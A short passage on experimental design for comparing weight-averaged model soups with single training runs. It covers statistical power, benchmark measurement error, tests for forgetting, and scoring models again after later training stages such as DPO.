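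Each soup counts as one observation, so the experiment needs many training runs. If the runs deviate independently, soups of four should have half the standard deviation of single runs. With normally distributed scores and negligible measurement error, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect that difference about 40% of the time with five soups, 77% with ten and 98% with twenty. Ten soups require 40 training runs, and the ten long single runs need as much compute again. That much training is realistic for a model with a billion parameters but hardly for one with 70 billion.

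Averaging weights does not remove the measurement error that a real benchmark adds, so the test needs many questions and several sampled answers to each. The experimenter could also record how often two weight-averaged models answer the same question differently, which can reveal instability that a total score does not show. To test for forgetting, they should compare models with equal preference scores.

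If another training stage follows, the comparison between a soup and a single run should include scores from after that stage. In one example from *No Pain, More Gain*, a merged model scored lower than an SFT model before MOPD but higher afterward. A soup that ties with a single run after SFT could still be a better or worse starting point for DPO.
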